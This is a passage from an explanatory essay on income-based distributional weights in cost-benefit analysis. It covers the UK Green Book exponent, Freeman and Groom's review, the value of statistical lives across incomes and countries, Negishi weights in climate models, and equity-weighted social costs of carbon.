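The February 2026 edition of the *Green Book* sets the exponent at 1.3. The UK government describes this as an estimate of η "based on a review of international evidence" and tells officials to adjust incomes for household size before applying it.

Officials don't have to weight the costs and benefits of every proposal. If a proposal has only small effects on distribution, they can describe these in words. If the effects are significant, they should analyse each group's costs and benefits, perhaps in plain money terms. They need to estimate the effects on people's *welfare* only if redistribution is one of the aims or the effects are very large. Anyone who uses weights must show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones. A minister considering the three-group policy would therefore see both +£100 and −£9. No rule determines which she should follow,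 because distribution is one of several things she has to balance in judging value for money.

The guidance also suggests testing how the result changes if the estimate of a group's income is wrong. In the example, with an exponent of 1.3, the total would be zero if the poorest households had about £22,150 instead of £20,000. An 11% error in their measured income would therefore change the total about as much as changing the exponent from 1.3 to 1.19.

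Freeman and Groom found that departments use weights inconsistently, and they recommended using them routinely. Many of the academics on their panels and their survey respondents worried that the official guidance on weights is underdeveloped.

### The American exponent of 1.4

The United States adopted a similar formula and dropped it within 15 months. In November 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to allow but not require agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, using an exponent of 1.4. An agency using these weights would have scored the three-group policy at −£17.

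In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that edition and restore the 2003 edition, which has no such formula. His order was part of a general drive to cut regulation and was not based on new estimates of η. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper published by Equitable Growth, argues that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies and would help overcome a bias against people with lower incomes.

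### From the evidence to 1.25

When Freeman and Groom began their review, the British government was using an exponent of 1.3 to compare people alive today and an exponent of 1 in the formula for the discount rate, where η determines how much less a pound is worth to people in a richer future. Freeman and Groom concluded that the most likely range for the UK was 1 to 1.5, and recommended 1.25 for both purposes.

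This number is the middle of Freeman and Groom's range, and no calculation produces it. In the technical annexes to their review, they say they were looking for "public social-valuation parameters", numbers for how a government should value gains to different people. A typical consumer's private preferences don't settle what those numbers should be. Freeman and Groom accept evidence from taxes, saving, life satisfaction, experiments and expert opinion, but treat none of it as "mechanically decisive". They test moral principles against their practical implications, ask how relevant each piece of evidence is to a public decision, and check the resulting number against what happens in markets and society. They call this triangulation and reflective equilibrium, a philosophers' term for adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

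Given the evidence they had, 1.25 is an understandable choice, because it is fairly close to most of the available figures without depending on any one of them. The pooled British estimate of about 1.5 was a reason to go above 1. The economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 1 and an average of 1.35, which was a reason not to go too far above 1. The philosophers' answer was 1.25, and the exponent already in use for weights was 1.3.

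The check against markets does less to support the choice. Freeman and Groom's formula for a riskless discount rate adds 0.5% for impatience to η times growth of 1.5% a year, then subtracts 0.5% for the possibility of economic disasters. At η = 1.25 the result is 1.875%, close to the return of slightly over 2% on government bonds that are protected against inflation. But the two 0.5% terms cancel, which leaves 1.5% times η. If those terms stay fixed, an η of 1.33 gives 2% and an η of 1.4 gives 2.1%, so bond yields give no reason to prefer 1.25 to slightly higher values. (Freeman and Groom then rounded the rate up to 2% anyway.)

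Freeman and Groom's description, "a deliberate social calibration", is therefore fair. A minister could prefer 1.1 or 1.4 and still be within the range they consider plausible, but the three-group policy passes at 1.1 and fails at 1.4. They acknowledge that their values "do not eliminate reasonable disagreement".

### One number for people and for time

Freeman and Groom say they use the same exponent for discounting over time and for weighting between people "for simplicity", and because the two are conceptually similar. Using one exponent also treats people with the same income consistently. If average income grows by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 47 years. With an exponent of 1 for time, a pound to an average person 47 years from now counts for half as much as a pound to an average person today, before any allowance for impatience. With an exponent of 1.3 between people, a pound to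 someone who has twice the average income today counts for 0.41 as much. Both people have the same income, and it is hard to see why a pound should do about a fifth less good for the one who is alive now. With an exponent of 1.25 for both purposes, a pound to either person counts for 0.42 as much.

We may have good reason to care more about inequality between neighbours than between generations. A rich neighbour can outbid a poor one for a house or have more influence over the council, which a rich great-grandchild can't do. But this has nothing to do with how much good an extra pound does, so if η is supposed to measure that, the concern should enter the analysis separately. Atkinson and colleagues found that survey respondents answer questions about inequality and about time very differently. Since Freeman and Groom are looking for a public standard of value, they can treat this difference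 as evidence about opinion without building it into the formula.

Using the same exponent for weights and discounting still leaves a choice of reference income. The weight formula compares each group's income with the median, while the discounting formula is based on average consumption. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to think carefully about which to use for weights. In the three-group example, the average income is £46,667, so using it as the reference would raise every weight by 21% at η = 1.25. The total would change from −£5 to −£6, but no choice of reference income would change its sign.

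The choice of reference matters when an analyst weights only some of the figures. Suppose a scheme costs the government £100, which she leaves unweighted, and brings £90 of benefits to median households. The scheme fails if the reference is the median, because the benefits still count as £90, but passes if it is the average, because they then count as £109. Leaving the government's costs unweighted assumes that they fall on people at the reference level, whose weight is 1, so changing the reference changes who is assumed to bear them.

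### The Treasury's response

HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes a formal response to Freeman and Groom. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% and agreed to review it every five years.

None of this establishes that the Treasury adopted 1.25 for distributional weights. The 3% rate consists of the rounded 2% plus 1% for risk, so ministers could accept it without taking a position on how to weight gains to rich and poor people. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual's page on the government website, describes the revision of 28 October 2026 in its change log as reflecting changes to discounting and doesn't mention weights. This is a slight reason to think 1.3 survived, though analysts should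 take the exponent from the revised manual itself. The three-group policy fails whether the exponent is 1.25 or 1.3.

### Harberger's wasteful transfers

Harberger has argued since the 1970s that weights like these would lead governments to approve very wasteful transfers. At an exponent of 1.3, a pound to the poorest household in the example counts as much as £6.06 to the richest. A project that took £6 from the richest household, gave £1 to the poorest and wasted £5 would pass the weighted test. The permitted waste grows with the income gap. A pound to someone on £10,000 counts as much as £49 to someone on £200,000, so a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one could lose almost 98% of the money and still count as an improvement.

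One reply is that passing shows only that a project is better than doing nothing. By Hendren's estimates for the United States, the tax system can give the poor a dollar at a cost to the rich of $1.50 to $2. If a similar transfer is available, it is better than the project that costs £6, and an analyst who considers both will recommend the transfer. She could get much the same effect by capping the weight on a pound to the poor at twice the weight on a pound to the rich.

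With weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, which are within that limit, the three-group policy passes with a total of +£80. The limit makes sense if the government will compensate the poorest households through the tax system. Otherwise, it prevents wasteful projects that help the poor but also allows projects that hurt them.

A defender of high weights could also accept Harberger's conclusion. Perhaps £1 really does more good for a person on £10,000 than £48 does for a person on £200,000, and the transfer seems outrageous only because we think of better uses for the lost £47. Few ministers would be persuaded by this, and people in most leaky-bucket studies accept only much smaller losses. But the extreme figures depend on η being constant between £10,000 and £200,000, and there is little evidence about η across incomes that far apart. Layard and colleagues, for instance, left out people with unusually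 high or low incomes. Someone who can't believe the figure of £49 has a reason to doubt the formula at the extremes, but not necessarily between £20,000 and £40,000, where it makes a pound worth about two and a half times as much to the poorer household.

Unweighted totals also lead to approvals that are hard to defend. For example, a scheme that takes £100 from the poorest household and gives £101 to the richest would count as an improvement.

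### Weights that rank policies in a circle

A different problem arises when people choose weights for reasons other than the value of money, as the economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 that governments could do. Economists usually start with a social welfare function and derive from it how much a pound to each person matters. Saez and Stantcheva start with the weights, and count a small change in taxes as an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. A libertarian could give more weight to people who have already paid more tax. Someone who cares only about ending poverty could weight everyone below the poverty line equally and give no weight to anyone above it. With a poverty line of £25,000, the three-group policy would then fail however much the other two groups gained.

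Saez and Stantcheva's method is attractive because it allows the standard formulas for the best tax system to include ideas such as fairness and desert. They also showed that no small change to a tax system chosen by this method could make everybody better off.

Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that such weights can imply that one tax policy is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first. In his model, this happens exactly when the weights don't have the same structure as utilitarian weights.

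A simpler case than Sher's shows how the circle arises. Suppose an analyst wants to reward hard work, so she gives a weight of 2 to full-time workers, 1.5 to three-quarter-time workers and 1 to half-time workers. Ben always works three-quarter time. Ann works full-time for £30,000 and would be just as content working half-time for £18,000.

While Ann works full-time, the analyst approves moving £100 from Ben to Ann, because her weighted gain of 200 is more than his weighted loss of 150. Ann then switches to the half-time job. This changes neither person's welfare, so the analyst has no objection. Ann's weight is now 1, and the analyst approves moving the £100 back to Ben, because his weighted gain of 150 is more than her weighted loss of 100. Ann then returns to full-time work, which again changes neither person's welfare. Ann and Ben are back where they started, but the analyst has counted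 two improvements and no losses.

If Ann's weight depended only on how well off she was, it would be the same in both jobs, and the analyst could not approve both transfers. Utilitarian and prioritarian weights meet this condition. The British formula does not fully meet it, because it uses income and ignores free time. With an exponent of 1.3, the formula gives Ann a weight of 1.45 in the full-time job and 2.82 in the half-time one. If Ben has £24,000, and therefore a weight of 1.94, the same circle appears with the transfers in the opposite order.

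Sher rejects one possible defence of freely chosen weights, which is that a government needs them only for the taxes it has now and never has to compare distant alternatives. He argues that if the present system turns out not to be the best, officials will have to examine others, and that anyone who can explain why one person gets more weight than another has also implied how to compare many other systems. He adds that a person with consistent but non-utilitarian views about taxes must disagree with any such set of weights somewhere, so a survey that turned her answers into weights would misrepresent her views.

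The problem is less serious for a single small project. If an analyst calculates all the weights from the same starting point and applies them to every option, each option gets one total and the ranking can't be circular. Circular rankings can arise over a long series of decisions, when the analyst recalculates the weights for each decision as people's circumstances change.

Sher would rather put values such as liberty or fairness into the objective openly and trade them off against welfare. This ranks policies consistently, but it may favour a much fairer policy even if it leaves everyone slightly worse off. He thinks people who take such values seriously should be willing to accept this.

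### What the exponent measures

Prioritarian weights avoid Sher's circle, and they show how an official can add a moral judgement to the value of money. Under the prioritarian formula, a group's full weight is

(median income / group income)^η × (welfare at the median / welfare of the group)^γ

Acland and Greenberg's division of labour fits this neatly. Analysts would supply the part with η, and elected officials would decide on γ.

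With η = 1, the three-group policy passes with a weighted total of £15. If an official also chooses γ = 1 and sets zero welfare at an income of £5,000, the three households' welfare levels are ln 4, ln 8 and ln 16, in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4. The poorest household's weight rises from 2 to 3 and the richest household's falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the total becomes −£29 and the policy fails. If the official sets zero welfare at £100 instead, the total is +£1 and it passes. She therefore has to choose the zero point as well as γ, and justify both on moral grounds.

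The division works only if the part with η is a matter of fact. Hammitt denies this, because choices about risk and saving don't show how much welfare a pound brings. Another reason for doubt is that people who work with the British exponent disagree about what it represents. In the *Green Book*, the government calls 1.3 an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility. Freeman and Groom call the same number an "inequality aversion parameter", and their own figure of 1.25 is partly a judgement about what a government ought to value.

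This disagreement affects how an official who wants to give the poor priority should calculate the weights. If the exponent measures only how much good a pound does, the official should also multiply by the part with γ. If the exponent already includes society's aversion to inequality, doing so would count the same moral concern twice. An exponent of 1.25 could mean that the value of a pound falls that fast as income rises, with no priority for the poor, or that it falls more slowly and the exponent already includes some priority for them.

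Evidence still limits the choice of η. Hardly anyone believes that an extra pound does as much good for someone on £80,000 as for someone on £20,000, and the published estimates make an exponent of zero very hard to defend. But the evidence supports a range of values, and the three-group policy passes in one part of that range and fails in the other. An analyst who picks 1.25 because it is in the middle has decided whether the poorest households lose their £30. Under Acland and Greenberg's own division, that looks like a decision for an elected official.

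## Valuing lives and climate damage when incomes differ

An analyst has to price a policy's effects before applying any weights. Willingness to pay rises with income, so some of those prices already depend on whether the people affected are rich or poor. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* describes a study near Los Angeles that used house prices to value a lower risk of forest fires and found that the benefits went mostly to richer homeowners. The choice of price matters most for deaths, because preventing them is a large part of what safety and pollution rules achieve.

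### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 for a measure that cuts her risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million, and the measure would save one life on average. Economists call this $1 million the value of a statistical life. The example comes from *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

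The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be. A government that uses the $1 million figure to decide whether to spend $900,000 on saving one more person is deciding how much to spend on a life. This is so even though economists often stress that the figure is a price for small risks and not for a person, and none of the 100,000 would agree to die for $1 million.

Adler uses a standard model to show why the figure rises with income. Let *u*(*y*) be a person's utility if she survives the year with income *y*, with death counted as zero, and let *p* be her chance of surviving. The value of a statistical life is then

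u(y) / (p × u′(y))

The numerator is what she would lose by dying, and *u*′(*y*) is what she would lose by giving up a pound or a dollar. A richer person would lose more by dying and misses each pound or dollar less, so she will pay more for safety.

Suppose utility is logarithmic (η = 1) and surviving on $1,000 a year would be no better than death. The value of a statistical life is then about $60,500 for a person with an income of $20,000 and a 1% risk of dying that year. For a person with an income of $100,000 and a 0.5% risk, it is about $463,000, so the value is 7.6 times as high when income is five times as high. With η = 2, the values are about $384,000 and $9.9 million, a ratio of 26.

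Adler points out that ratios this high don't fit what researchers observe. In the average that Acland and Greenberg cited, the value rises by 0.6% when income rises by 1%. At that rate, someone with ten times the income would pay only about four times as much for the same safety.

### One value for every citizen

Most governments ignore these differences among their own citizens. The United States, for example, uses one value for all Americans. Adler notes that if it used a separate value for each income group and no weights, its analysts would recommend putting hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods, even if nobody compensated the people living there.

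The main argument for a single value is that citizens have equal standing. A poor woman's figure is low because she has little money, not because she cares less about staying alive or because her death would be a smaller loss. A government meant to protect everyone can hardly tell the residents of one district that their deaths matter less because their wages are lower.

The argument against using the same value per life for everyone is that poor people may have to buy more safety than they want. In Adler's example with η = 2, the poorer person would pay $3.84 to cut her risk of dying by one in 100,000, and the richer person would pay $99.50. If the government uses a population average of about $4.2 million per life, it values the same cut at $42.33 for everyone. Suppose a safety standard cuts the risk by this much but adds $40 to the price of an appliance that only poor people buy. The standard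 would pass a cost-benefit test, even though every buyer would rather have kept the money.

The strength of this objection depends on who pays. It is strongest for product standards, because buyers usually bear the cost, and much weaker for an ambulance service funded by general taxation. A poor household might prefer cash to faster ambulances, but it still gains from them if richer taxpayers pay most of the cost. Equal standing is also a better reason for giving people equal protection at public expense than for making them buy it.

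Weights can preserve each person's own value without letting the rich count for more simply because they have more money. Adler compares the methods for two groups of equal size, one at each of the two incomes. The first two columns of figures show the highest charge per person at which a one-in-100,000 cut in risk would pass.

| Method | Both groups are protected and pay the same | Only the poor are protected, and they pay | Moving a risk from the rich to the poor |
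|---|---|---|---|
| Own values, no weights | $51.67 | $3.84 | Passes |
| Own values, utilitarian weights | $7.54 | $3.84 | Barely passes |
| Own values, prioritarian weights (γ = 1) | $7.37 | $3.84 | Fails |
| One average value, no weights | $42.33 | $42.33 | Makes no difference |

With either kind of weights, an analyst never charges the poor more than $3.84 for protection that only they receive. More surprisingly, a utilitarian in this model would move a risk from a richer person to a poorer one. The utilitarian weight is the expected value of an extra dollar, *p* × *u*′(*y*). Multiplying the value of a statistical life by this weight gives *u*(*y*), the utility of being alive on that income, which is 4% higher for the richer person. Someone who finds this unacceptable can give priority to the worse off, as the prioritarian does, or insist that lives count equally whatever the model implies.

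### Two countries with a tenfold income gap

The same methods give much larger differences between countries. Suppose average income is $50,000 in one country and $5,000 in another, and the value of a statistical life is 100 times income in both, or $5 million and $500,000. The next table uses the richer country as the reference, so that country's weight is always 1. The last column shows the most a person in the poorer country could have to pay to cut her own risk of death by one in 100,000.

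| Method | A life in the richer country | A life in the poorer country | Highest charge in the poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values, no weights | $5 million | $0.5 million | $5 |
| Own values, η = 1 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 |
| Own values, η = 1.25 | $5 million | $8.9 million | $5 |
| One value, no weights | $5 million | $5 million | $50 |
| One value, η = 1 on everything | $5 million | $50 million | $50 |
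| One value, η = 1 on money only | $5 million | $5 million | $5 |

Without weights, one life in the richer country counts as much as ten in the poorer one. Weights with η = 1 multiply every gain and loss in the poorer country by ten, so lives in the two countries count equally. With η = 1.25, the weight is about 17.8, and a life in the poorer country counts 1.8 times as much as one in the richer country.

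An analyst who uses one value for everyone and then applies income weights to it corrects for income twice. Replacing $500,000 with $5 million already multiplies the value by ten, as a weight with η = 1 would. The IPCC made this point in 2001, saying that using an average value implies income weights with an elasticity of one. If the analyst multiplies by ten again, a life in the poorer country counts as much as ten in the richer one. She also overcharges the poor again, because she values their safety, relative to their money, at ten times what they do.

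She can avoid this either by starting from what each person would pay and weighting all of it, or by using one value for lives and weighting only gains and losses of money. The two methods give the same results when η = 1.

They are the same only because the value of a life was proportional to income. If that value rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, using a single value for everyone corrects only part of the difference that weights with η = 1.25 would. Applied to people's own values, those weights would then count a life in the poorer country about 4.5 times as much as one in the richer country.

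It is hard to believe that staying alive does a person more good because she is poor. In Adler's model it never does, because as income rises, the value of a life rises at least as fast as the value of an extra dollar falls. A ratio of 1.8 or 4.5 therefore suggests that η is too high, that people's choices about risk don't follow the model, or that the exponent already includes some moral priority for the poor. The British exponent of 1.3 has the same ambiguity.

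Another way to treat lives equally is to count everything in years of life instead of money, as in Hammitt's example of two health policies. If people in the richer country would pay ten times as much for a year, this has the same effect as weights with η = 1. Counting in years assumes that a year of life does everyone the same amount of good. This is only roughly true, since years of illness are worse than healthy ones and some lives go better than others, but it is much safer than assuming that a dollar does everyone the same good.

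Officials can avoid pricing lives if they only need to find the cheapest way of saving them. The UK government recommends comparing options by cost alone when nobody can put a price on the benefits. Such a comparison can show that one flood barrier saves lives more cheaply than another, but not whether either is worth building. The method also counts every life equally if the analyst divides the cost by the number of people saved.

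### The price of a year of wellbeing

British Treasury guidance from 2021 also sets a standard monetary value for life satisfaction. The unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with £10,000 and £16,000 as alternatives for testing. A befriending scheme that raises the satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for two years therefore produces 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million.

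Each unit of satisfaction has the same price, no matter who gains it or where they start on the scale, so adding up the units gives a utilitarian sum that measures welfare by satisfaction. This sum depends on people using the scale in similar ways, and it is uncertain whether they do.

It raises the same problem of double correction as the value of life. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a household on £80,000 would give up four times as much money for an extra point as one on £20,000. The standard price of £13,000 already removes that difference, as weights with η = 1 would. If an analyst then applied the British exponent of 1.3, she would value a point at about £32,000 for the poorer household and £5,300 for the richer one. Neither the standard price nor the falling value of money justifies treating the same improvement in satisfaction as six times more important for the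 poorer household. To be consistent, she should leave the £13,000 unweighted and apply the weights to changes in money.

### The 1995 dispute over lives in poor countries

In 1995, governments reacted badly to an IPCC chapter that valued lives differently between countries. A group of economists, including David Pearce of University College London, had written the chapter on the costs of climate change for the IPCC's second major report. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the economists valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. They based these figures on what people were willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death.

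Governments discussed a summary of the work in Geneva in late July. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Delegations refused to accept the summary because it implicitly endorsed the unequal values, and they called for one value for everyone, preferably the higher one. An Indian statement reproduced by the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, called the economists' procedures "absurd and discriminatory". Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, told the IPCC's leaders that he objected too, and The Independent quoted him as calling the calculations "ludicrous".

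Much of the anger came from what the numbers implied for policy. Suppose climate change kills nine people in poor countries for every one in a rich country. At the economists' values, ten deaths cost $1.5 million plus 9 × $100,000, or $2.4 million, compared with $15 million if every death is valued at the rich-country figure. Critics feared that the lower total would give rich countries, which had produced most of the emissions, an excuse to do little about them.

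David Pearce replied that the critics did not understand the chapter's method, Times Higher Education reported. He had a point, because the values were estimates of what people would pay, which does differ between countries. The chapter explained that the differences would disappear if analysts used weights inversely related to income when adding up the damage. But most of the global totals in the studies it reviewed did not use such weights. An analyst who adds up what people in rich and poor countries would pay, and compares the sum with the cost of cutting emissions, is doing more than describing how people spend their money.

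Governments changed the summary but not the chapter. The final *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. According to the summary, using a global average for every life could leave total damage unchanged while greatly increasing the developing world's share. In the example, valuing every death at the average of $240,000 keeps the total at $2.4 million but raises the poor countries' share from 38% to 90%. The summary also states that using rich countries' values everywhere would make the estimated damage several times larger.

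In 2001 the IPCC favoured a single average value for all lives and cited an estimate of about 1 million euros. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeated the recommendation to treat lives equally. The US Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless used unequal values in 2023, when it estimated the worldwide damage from carbon emissions. It assumed that people's willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death was proportional to their country's average income, so one Swiss death counted about as much as 20 deaths in Bangladesh. The agency said these figures described willingness to pay, not how much it valued people's lives, much the same defence as in 1995. Within the United States, it still used one value for everyone.

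### How Negishi weights remove the reason to redistribute

Economists who model climate policy have to compare gains and losses in rich and poor countries even when no lives are at stake. Many divide the world into regions and find the policies that maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility. If utility is logarithmic and every person has the same weight, a dollar does ten times as much good in a region with a tenth of the income per person. The optimal policy is then to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, and these transfers are so large that they obscure anything the model might have shown about carbon.

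The usual solution is Negishi weights, which give each person's utility a weight of 1/*u*′(*c*), where *c* is her consumption. With logarithmic utility, a person who consumes $50,000 gets a weight of 50,000 and one who consumes $5,000 gets a weight of 5,000. An extra dollar is worth 1/50,000 to the first and 1/5,000 to the second, so after weighting it counts as 1 for both. Moving money between them no longer increases the total, so the model leaves incomes as they are.

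Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains where Negishi weights came from. Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a suitably weighted sum of utilities gives the outcome of a competitive market. In 1996 William Nordhaus and Zili Yang adapted the idea for RICE, a model of the climate and the economy, and recalculated the weights for every period. They wanted to exclude large transfers between regions, which they thought politically unrealistic, and to get the same carbon price everywhere, so that the world would cut emissions at the lowest cost in money. Several other well-known models also use Negishi weights.

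Critics object that the method treats the welfare of people in rich countries as more important. Elizabeth Stanton also finds it inconsistent, because the same models assume that a dollar will do less good for people in the future because they will be richer, but do not apply this reasoning to rich and poor people alive today. Recalculating the weights in each period also changes how much the people in the model save, so their saving no longer matches the preferences that the modeller gave them.

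Nordhaus defends maximising the weighted sum as a way to simulate markets, not as a claim about what is best. He wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation "is purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This defence works if people use the results only to describe or predict. It fails when someone says the world ought to adopt the carbon price from such a model, because that recommendation needs a moral reason for the weights.

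Some economists say instead that governments should cut emissions efficiently and deal with inequality through separate transfers. This resembles Kaplow's argument about income tax, but there is no world government to tax rich countries and help poor ones. Large transfers would also change the efficient amount of emissions, because people with more money are willing to pay more to prevent climate damage.

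### Carbon prices without Negishi weights

Lang keeps political limits separate from moral weights. He adds a constraint that prevents the model from recommending transfers between regions, but he counts everyone's utility equally, so the recommendations can still reflect who suffers from climate change and who pays to prevent it.

Suppose the world has a rich region and a poor one with a tenth of its income per head, and utility is logarithmic. Another tonne of carbon dioxide does $30 of damage in the rich region and $20 in the poor one. With Negishi weights, the best carbon price is $50 in both regions, the sum of the damages. With equal weights, a dollar in the poor region counts as much as ten in the rich one, so the damage is $30 + $200, or $230 in rich-region dollars. The best policy is then a price of $230 in the rich region and $23 in the poor one, since giving up $23 hurts people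 in the poor region as much as giving up $230 does in the rich one.

If the price has to be the same everywhere, the best price depends on who makes the extra cuts in emissions. Suppose the poor region makes a quarter of them. At a price of *P*, cutting one more tonne costs on average (0.75 + 0.25 × 10)*P*, or 3.25*P* in rich-region dollars. This equals the damage of $230 when *P* is about $71, above the Negishi price of $50. If the poor region makes half the cuts, the best price is only about $42. Both methods give $50 if the poor region makes 40% of the cuts, because it also suffers 40% of the damage in money terms.

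Caring about inequality can therefore lead to either a higher or a lower carbon price. Lang proves more generally that a common price is higher with equal weights if poor regions suffer a lot from each extra tonne and would cut their emissions relatively little in response to a higher price. Population growth also matters, because fast-growing regions will have more people in the future, when most of the damage will happen.

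In simulations with RICE, Lang found that the common carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher with equal weights than with Negishi weights. When he let prices differ between regions, they rose in rich countries and fell in poor ones, and total emissions were 21% lower. Africa accounts for most of the increase in the common price because it has the highest damage from an extra tonne of emissions and the fastest population growth. The best common price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States. Lang compares the Negishi result to an election with one vote per dollar, and the equal-weights result to an election with approximately one vote per person.

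If carbon prices differ between places, factories may move to where carbon is cheaper. Lang suggests that border charges and binding limits on emissions could prevent this.

### How much equity weights raise the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge rules that cut emissions. In 1995 the IPCC reported that published estimates ranged from $5 to $125 per tonne of carbon, or about $1 to $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 1990 dollars. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, without distributional weights.

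Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated what would happen if the agency applied the short-lived American weights, with their exponent of 1.4, to every country's income relative to the US median. A country with a third of US income would get a weight of nearly 5. Economists often call such weights equity weights. The calculation used one of the agency's three models, which gives $185 without weights.

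The social cost of carbon came to more than $1,300 per tonne. To separate the effect of the weights from that of discounting, Prest and colleagues also calculated the figure without weights, changing nothing else. The weights alone had raised it nearly eightfold. They have such a large effect because the median American is richer than over 90% of the world's people, so most of the damage gets a weight above 1.

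| Exponent in the weights | Increase in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 4 times |
| 1.4 | Nearly 8 times |
| 1.5 | About 10 times |
| 2 | More than 25 times |

The weighted figure also depends on how heavily future welfare is discounted. With an exponent of 1.4, it is about $400 if people's future welfare counts for 1.5% less each year, and more than $1,300 if it counts for only 0.1% less. A higher η also raises the discount rate, so the social cost of carbon falls at first as η rises from zero, then rises once the greater weight on poor countries outweighs this effect.

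The $1,300 is in dollars that are each worth as much as a dollar to the median American. If the reference were someone with a quarter of that income, the same damage would be about $187, close to the unweighted estimate. As with weights inside one country, the choice of reference doesn't change whether a policy passes if the analyst weights the costs in the same way. A climate rule that costs Americans $500 per tonne passes when the damage is valued at $1,300, and still passes at $187 because its weighted cost falls to about $72.

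This also helps explain why weights raise the social cost of carbon eightfold in one study but the common carbon price by only 15% in another. The social cost of carbon measures only the damage. In the example with two regions, equal weights raise the damage from $50 to $230, but they raise the common price only to $71 or lower it to $42, because people in the poor region also pay for some of the cuts.

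The dollar value assigned to each death also affects these figures. The agency set that value in proportion to national income, so with an exponent of 1.4, a death in a country with a tenth of US income counts about 2.5 times as much as an American death. If the agency had used the American value for every death in the world and applied the same weights, a death in that country would have counted 25 times as much as an American death.

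Prest and colleagues weighted whole countries, and expect that allowing for inequality within countries would raise the figure further. How analysts estimate damage can also change the total. Carbon Pulse's *Social cost of carbon reaches almost $300/t* (2024) reports on a study that found existing estimates leave out important effects on human welfare.

A government must also decide whether to count damage to foreigners. Leaving them out gives them a weight of zero and can reduce the social cost of carbon by a factor of ten. The UK government defines social value as the value a proposal brings to UK residents. But British officials base their carbon prices on the cost of meeting climate targets, so they don't have to add up damage across countries. Whoever chooses the targets makes the comparison between people instead.

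Germany uses equity weights in its official estimate of climate damage, with German income as the reference. The United States did not use equity weights in its official estimate during the period when its guidance allowed them.

### Weights based on property rights

Both Negishi weights and equal weights leave open who ought to pay for climate change. Lang, Gordon and Kotchen connect this question to property rights in *Coase Meets Negishi*, a working paper from November 2026. The title refers to Ronald Coase, an economist who studied how polluters and their victims could bargain once the law defines each side's rights.

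Suppose a rich region produces all the emissions and a poor region suffers all the damage. The efficient policy is to spend $30 billion on cutting emissions, which leaves $20 billion of damage. If the rich region has a right to pollute, the poor region pays for the cuts and bears the remaining damage, for a total of $50 billion. If the poor region has a right to be free of pollution, the rich region bears the full $50 billion, because it pays for the cuts and compensates the poor region for the remaining damage. With no transfers, the rich region pays $30 billion and the poor region bears $20 billion.

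In their January 2026 draft, Lang and colleagues show that each of these arrangements corresponds to a different set of welfare weights. They call the first set "beneficiary pays" weights and the second "polluter pays" weights. Negishi weights correspond to the arrangement without transfers, which implicitly mixes the two kinds of rights. All three outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. They differ only in who bears the costs of climate change and of preventing it.

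Lang and colleagues use the two new sets of weights to define two kinds of payment between countries that governments already negotiate over: money for cutting emissions in other countries and compensation for "loss and damage" from climate change.

These weights have a different purpose from equity weights. A utilitarian wants to help poor countries because a dollar does more good there, whoever caused the damage. Someone who believes polluters should pay wants them to compensate rich victims too, and doesn't need to know how much welfare a dollar brings to either side. But she does need a moral or legal argument about who had the right to use the atmosphere. A modeller who chooses Negishi weights to avoid disputes about global inequality still takes a side in the dispute over that right, because she leaves the victims to bear whatever damage remains.

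## Checking and reporting the judgements

A minister or journalist who receives a cost-benefit analysis usually looks at the total first. To see how much that total depends on somebody's judgement, she needs a table of each group's gains and losses in plain money, the total at several values of η, and the switching values at which the verdict changes.

The appraisal guide from MHCLG, the British housing ministry, includes a model summary table for a loan to help an aerospace manufacturer build on polluted land. The benefits are £20 million and the public cost is £10 million, which counts as "high" value for money. The table also shows that the rating would drop to "medium" if the benefits were £5 million lower, so readers can consider whether an error of that size is likely. But it has no rows for income groups, so readers can't see how the £20 million is divided among them.

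In the policy with three income groups, the switching value of η is about 1.19. Switching values for the other figures can be just as useful. At the British exponent of 1.3, the policy would pass if the poorest households lost £26 each instead of £30, so before arguing about the exponent, it is worth asking how the analyst arrived at £30.

### Verdicts that hold across a range

People who can't agree on one value of η may still agree on a range. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, assuming either that welfare was fully comparable between people or, following Robbins, that it was not comparable at all. Yet people often make judgements that fit neither assumption. Pivato recalls Sen's question about whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, which people can answer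 without an exact scale of welfare.

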